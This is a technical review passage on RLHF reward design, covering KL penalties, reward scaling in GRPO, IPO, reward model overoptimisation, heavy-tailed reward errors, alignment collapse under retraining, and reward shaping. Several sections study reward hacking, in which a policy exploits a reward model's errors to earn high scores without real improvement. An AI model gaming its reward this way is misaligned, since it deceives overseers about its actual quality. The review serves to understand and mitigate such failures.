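These results support the claim that dividing the reward weakens terms that aren't divided too, but they don't confirm the exact numbers in the three-answer example. TTRL's reward changes with the policy because it favours whichever answer is already most common, whereas a frozen reward model's scores stay fixed. Hwang and Hwang also chose the maths problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them, and they tested a bonus on those problems instead of a KL penalty.

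### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal-policy formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A constant reward is evidence that favours no answer, so the posterior equals the prior. Scaling the reward up strengthens the evidence, and scaling it down weakens it.

They argue that this view separates the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure to reach the right one. Choosing β or the reward's scale defines the target, so a bad choice is the first kind of failure. GRPO's division makes the two harder to separate, because the strength of the evidence then depends on the policy's current behaviour, and the target moves as the policy learns.

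Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They point out that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They infer that the divergence explains the success of RLHF. This is harder to generalise because a KL penalty mostly hindered the training of Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model. But Magistral was trained on problems with checkable answers and needed other measures against entropy collapse, so it doesn't show that a penalty is unnecessary for learned rewards.

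Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the Bayesian view. It offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and it doesn't explain why the expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence in earlier experiments. It also takes the reward as given, but if a few answers have enormous errors in their scores, a policy can earn a high learned reward without moving far from the reference model.

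### When preferences are almost certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty fails when people almost always prefer one answer. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. This factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, so if everyone prefers A, the policy never gives B, however large β is.

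Small samples can look this certain by chance: if 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose it about half the time.

Their solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. An answer's reward is the chance that people prefer it to an answer drawn from a comparison distribution. This reward can't go below 0 or above 1, so the penalty always has something to weigh against. For two answers, with comparisons drawn equally from both and β at 0.1:

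| Share who prefer A | Odds of A multiplied by, Bradley–Terry | Odds of A multiplied by, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 12 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

The argument applies most directly to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is more robust because its reward model underfits the labels. Regularisation keeps the reward gaps finite, so the KL penalty still works.

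GRPO with groups of two has a similar limit. Its advantages are always 1 and −1 when the two rewards differ, so with two possible answers and the ordinary KL penalty, GRPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β). This multiplier is the same for every reward gap, whereas IPO's still grows with the share of people who prefer an answer.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses an IPO-based method and repeats the earlier argument for a bounded reward, that an unbounded one can overwhelm the KL penalty. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) examines a different problem, that IPO's rewards depend on which answers people compare. Changing those answers changes the rewards, even if people's preferences stay the same.

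Two other papers question how much IPO's version of the penalty guarantees. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the IPO loss controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Suppose the training data compares A with B but never mentions C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one that gives them 7.5%, 2.5% and 90%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. The second policy might be very far from the reference policy without having a higher loss.

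*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the worse answer. With β at 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the policy's odds of giving the chosen answer over the rejected one are 148 times the reference policy's. If the reference policy was 200 times as likely to give the rejected answer, the trained policy still favours that answer. This bound on the change in odds keeps the penalty effective, but it also limits how far the policy can correct the reference policy.

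### Can the penalty drown out what people prefer?

Xiao and colleagues make the opposite complaint to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They worry that the penalty preserves too much of the reference policy. In their view, if 70% of people prefer A to B, the policy should give A 70% of the time and B 30%. At a β of 1, the best policy does this only if the reference policy gives both answers equally often:

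| Reference policy's share for A | Best policy's share for A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the policy almost always gives the answer that most people reject, even though the reward model is exactly right. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which one answer disappears. They prove that other divergences of the same family don't remove the bias. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy's relative preference was often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that answer length is the cause, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

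Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for randomness, which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r(y)). On its own, this made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and without the reference policy nothing reliably prevents the model from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference policy back for answers to which it assigns a low probability. The revised method reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The method was designed to optimise something close to this divergence, so the reductions don't show that people liked the answers more.

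Comparing individual answers may also overstate the loss of minority views. A policy can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, so one wording can be far less likely than a particular recommendation of coffee even if the policy recommends the two drinks equally often. To show that an opinion has disappeared, researchers would need to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it. Matching the policy's probabilities to the split in people's preferences is also not always desirable. If 90% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, few would want the policy to give the wrong one 10% of the time.

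If the goal is for a policy to match the proportions in people's preferences, the rewards must keep the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model defines them, and unit-variance scaling changes that scale. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Dividing the rewards by a standard deviation of 2 reduces the gap to 0.42. With a β of 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the policy then gives A only 60% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 on the original scale raises A's share too far, to 98% even if the reference policy gave A only 1% of the time.

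## Does a reward model lose its ordering as the policy moves away from its training data?

A reward model often loses its ordering on the policy's new answers. A frozen reward model always ranks the same answers in the same way, but reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy gives. The new answers can become so alike that there is little left to rank, or so unfamiliar that the reward model ranks them wrongly.

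Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data. It scores three answers to one prompt at different stages of training:

| The policy's answers | True quality | Learned reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Within-prompt variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Nearly alike | 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 | 2.02, 2.01, 2.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
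| Unfamiliar and far too long | −1, 0, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |

Per-prompt scaling turns the rewards in every row into about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which magnifies the trivial differences and does not correct the reversed order. Engineers can sample more varied answers or move on to other prompts when the answers are alike, but they need new comparisons or a limit on how far the policy moves when the answers are unfamiliar.

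### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one test, they trained the reward predictor only on comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor captured only part of the true reward because the agent met new situations as it learned. Clips of a beginner presumably show many missed balls and few points won, which would teach the predictor more about losing than about winning. The predictor hadn't become constant, since the agent still learned to keep the ball in play. The agent trained on normalised rewards in this test too, but normalisation couldn't add information missing from the comparisons. They concluded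 that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

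Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in the gold score closely followed:

Best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. A larger β makes the peak earlier and lower, and larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

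Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in learned reward:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, no matter how hard engineers optimise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, and give answer length as an example.

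They also normalised the scores, but only after the experiments, to make the reward models comparable. They point out that normalising earlier would not have affected best-of-n. It probably would not have affected reinforcement learning either, because Adam cancels changes of scale. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so normalising could not have changed the balance between reward and penalty in those runs.

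In separate runs, they varied the KL penalty. For a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the learned score but did not change the gold score. It made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert reports that a KL penalty was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

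Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in methods such as direct preference optimisation. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. They have no reward scores to normalise, so normalisation can't cause their overoptimisation.

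### How far can a dataset take the policy?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If engineers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most:

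σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of the rest. At best, the policy picks the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Moving the policy further than the data supports can't raise this limit.

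They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score over a range of best-of-n settings. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these scores and one based on log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better. The evidence for the square root is stronger with the larger reward models. In either case, the gains from more data are small, since 500 times as many comparisons multiply √(log M) by only 1.4.

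Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. They left policy training to future work. Training can produce answers that the starting policy almost never gives.

The harm from a wrong ranking also depends on which answers it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes measures of accuracy that account for this. These measures usually predicted a policy's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

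### Do the reward gaps shrink during training?

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts at several points in training and calculated the difference between their rewards. The variance of these differences, which is twice the average within-prompt variance, fell as training went on. The rewards for answers to the same prompt were therefore moving closer together, which gave the policy a weaker signal.

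Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart, but the variance would also fall under a perfect reward model if the policy's answers became more alike. To find out which happened, people would have to compare the later answers. If they clearly preferred some answers to others that the reward model scored almost the same, the problem would be in the reward model.

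Their method, MetaRM, retrains the reward model to separate the policy's new answers without new labels. Each training step has three parts:

1. Temporarily change the reward model's parameters to widen the gaps between its scores for new answers.
2. Measure how well the changed model fits the old human comparisons, and calculate the gradient that would improve the fit.
3. Apply that gradient to the original parameters.

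The method favours parameters that allow wider gaps between the scores of new answers while still fitting the old labels. But it favours a gap in either direction, so the reward model can give two new answers very different scores and still rank them wrongly.

Dou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models over several rounds, and people compared their outputs with those of the model from before reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, the trained model won 48% of comparisons in the first round, 72% in the third and 68% in the fourth. MetaRM also beat ordinary PPO on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, winning 54% to 67% of comparisons and losing 5% to 27%. These comparisons used MetaRM's best round, which favours it. The results suggest that the method helps, but not that restored gaps were the reason.

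### Why more of the same data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a reward model can misrank new answers even with unlimited training data. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to approximate them, and training finds the approximation that works best on the starting policy's answers. A later policy gives different answers, for which a different approximation would work better. In the same way, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve fits another stretch poorly.

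They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give each pair a weight:

weight = [π(A) × π(B)] / [π₀(A) × π₀(B)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that produced the data. If answer A has become four times as likely and answer B half as likely, the pair counts double. This weighting fits the reward model to the answers the current policy tends to give, without new labels.

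This works only while the old data still contains such answers. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical answer from the new policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as under the old one. The old data would contain few such answers, so a handful of pairs with huge weights could dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues mention ways to flatten the weights, which makes them steadier but less accurate. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, their method performed better than ordinary PPO and direct preference optimisation.

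*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the same shift in a formal bound on how well a trained policy will perform. The bound separates the errors due to changing answers, limited sampling and clipping the estimated KL penalty.

Some rewards remain reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a language model's estimated probability that an answer is right. The researchers checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per training run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat as the policy changed.

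Even so, in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, which left the policy almost no usable signal.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a more extreme failure. They write the learned reward as true utility plus an error, U = V + X, and ask whether a KL penalty ensures that V rises with U. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that for every t > 0:

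e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true utility is light-tailed, utility can stay at about the reference policy's level while the learned reward grows without limit.

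To see why, suppose a policy moves a share 5/t of its answers above a reward of t. This adds about 5 or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such rewards were to begin with:

| Reward threshold t | Share of answers moved above it | KL if the original chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
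| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 | 5.0 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy's average reward is much higher, but its behaviour has barely improved, since it gives the same answers as before 99.9995% of the time. Scaling the reward to unit variance doesn't prevent this, because a heavy-tailed reward divided by a constant is still heavy-tailed.

If the learned reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But they acknowledge that errors don't seem to be independent of utility in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell as optimisation continued, so light tails alone don't make it safe to weaken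 the penalty.

The evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the rewards were roughly normal. Results from random token strings were less clear for this model. The researchers also searched for strings with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and these tests cover only two reward models.

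The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. They suggest preventing the problem with a light-tailed or bounded reward, but the bound has to apply to each answer's score. Bounding only the average makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its limit, the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence to almost zero.

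Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises the policy more for making very rare answers common. It proves that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the learned reward for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones. This limit doesn't guarantee any gain in true utility, however.

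### When retraining strengthens the errors

The Pong result suggests that retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers would help. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts a benefit, if its constants stay the same after each retraining. Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would add βd × log k to the gold score.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining a reward model can fail. The policy generates the answers that people will compare, so it affects what the next reward model learns. Standard training ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and its poor but high-scoring answers become the next training data. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can reinforce the errors, and they call the result alignment collapse.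 In this kind of collapse, the reward keeps favouring the wrong answers rather than becoming constant.

They treat training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. A policy that took this response into account would maximise:

current reward + effect of the answer on future rewards, through retraining

Calculating the second term exactly is too expensive for large models. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, a simple approximation is:

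−(learned reward − true utility) × (sensitivity of the reward to the model's parameters)²

The correction lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. If the squared sensitivity is 0.5 and the correction has a weight of 1, the reward drops from 3 to 2 for an answer with a true value of 1, and rises from 1 to 2 for an answer with a true value of 3.

Engineers don't know the true utility, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high, so the method discourages that answer. They call the general approach foresighted policy optimisation (FPO).

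In a small simulation with known utility, ordinary training moved towards the best action and then drifted away. FPO reached it, but this version of FPO had access to the true utility. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true utility, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training. Ackermann and colleagues' explanation also assumes a reward model that can't represent human preferences, so a better reward model might remove much of the need for either correction.

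The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, with another copy of the model standing in for human labellers. Over 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers, learned from the one with the highest corrected score, and supplied new data for the reward model. Another language model then compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
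|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the labeller's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO without them, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version in the top row could consult the stand-in labeller when it chose answers. The more practical version, which could not, won only 41 more comparisons than it lost. Gauthier and colleagues also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn and may have made collapse more likely. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

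### Limiting the reward for very high scores

A different defence is to give the policy less reason to chase extreme scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt:

PAR reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(answer) − r(reference answer)]))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the predicted chance that people prefer the answer to the reference. The subtraction cancels any prompt offset. The sigmoid always slopes upwards, so it preserves the strict order of the answers, whereas clipping can create ties. But it shrinks the gaps at the top:

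| Two raw scores, relative to the reference | PAR rewards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.881 and 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.9933 and 0.9975 | 0.0042 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.99995 and 0.99998 | 0.00003 |

At a raw score of 5 above the reference, the slope is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero. In bfloat16, scores of 7 and 8 above the reference would both round to 1. The smaller gaps also let a KL penalty restrain the policy. With a coefficient of 0.01, the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer scoring 6 over one scoring 5 by e¹⁰⁰ under the raw reward, but by only about 1.5 under PAR.

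Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. A language model judged the results against the policy from before reinforcement learning, which scores 50% by definition. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, were:

| Method | After one full pass through the data | At the checkpoint with the best test win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
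| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 70.6% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Scaling rewards to unit variance leaves their ordering unchanged and, as that would suggest, didn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model. Scaling by the running minimum and maximum also leaves the ordering unchanged at each step, but it did much better. One likely reason is that it divides by a larger number. For thousands of roughly normal scores, the range is about seven or eight standard deviations, so the KL penalty is that many times larger relative to the reward than under unit-variance scaling. In another test, Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate also improved.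 When they trained for a second pass, the minimum–maximum method failed but PAR still worked.

According to the abstract, PAR leads competing methods by at least five percentage points on this benchmark. But in the table, its lead over the minimum–maximum method is only 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

PAR's main benefit is that engineers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. It didn't raise peak performance, and Fu and colleagues expect that it would also fail if training continued long enough. With good independent tests, engineers could stop ordinary PPO near its peak and get about the same result. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends such tests, along with tracking the distribution of scores and looking for answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support.

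The lost separation did little harm here because the high scores were unreliable. The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's win rates up to about 80%, after which the win rates dropped suddenly. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a raw score only 1.4 above the reference. If a reward model were accurate at higher scores, PAR would slow learning where real improvements were still possible. A stronger reference answer would help, because it moves good answers back to the steep part of the curve.

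GRPO largely undoes PAR's compression of high rewards. Raw scores of 5, 6 and 7 above the reference become PAR rewards of 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.31, 0.35 and 0.96. Without PAR, the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, PAR did only slightly better than the unmodified reward late in training, and the unmodified reward didn't lead to reward hacking either. They attribute the absence of hacking to GRPO having no critic.
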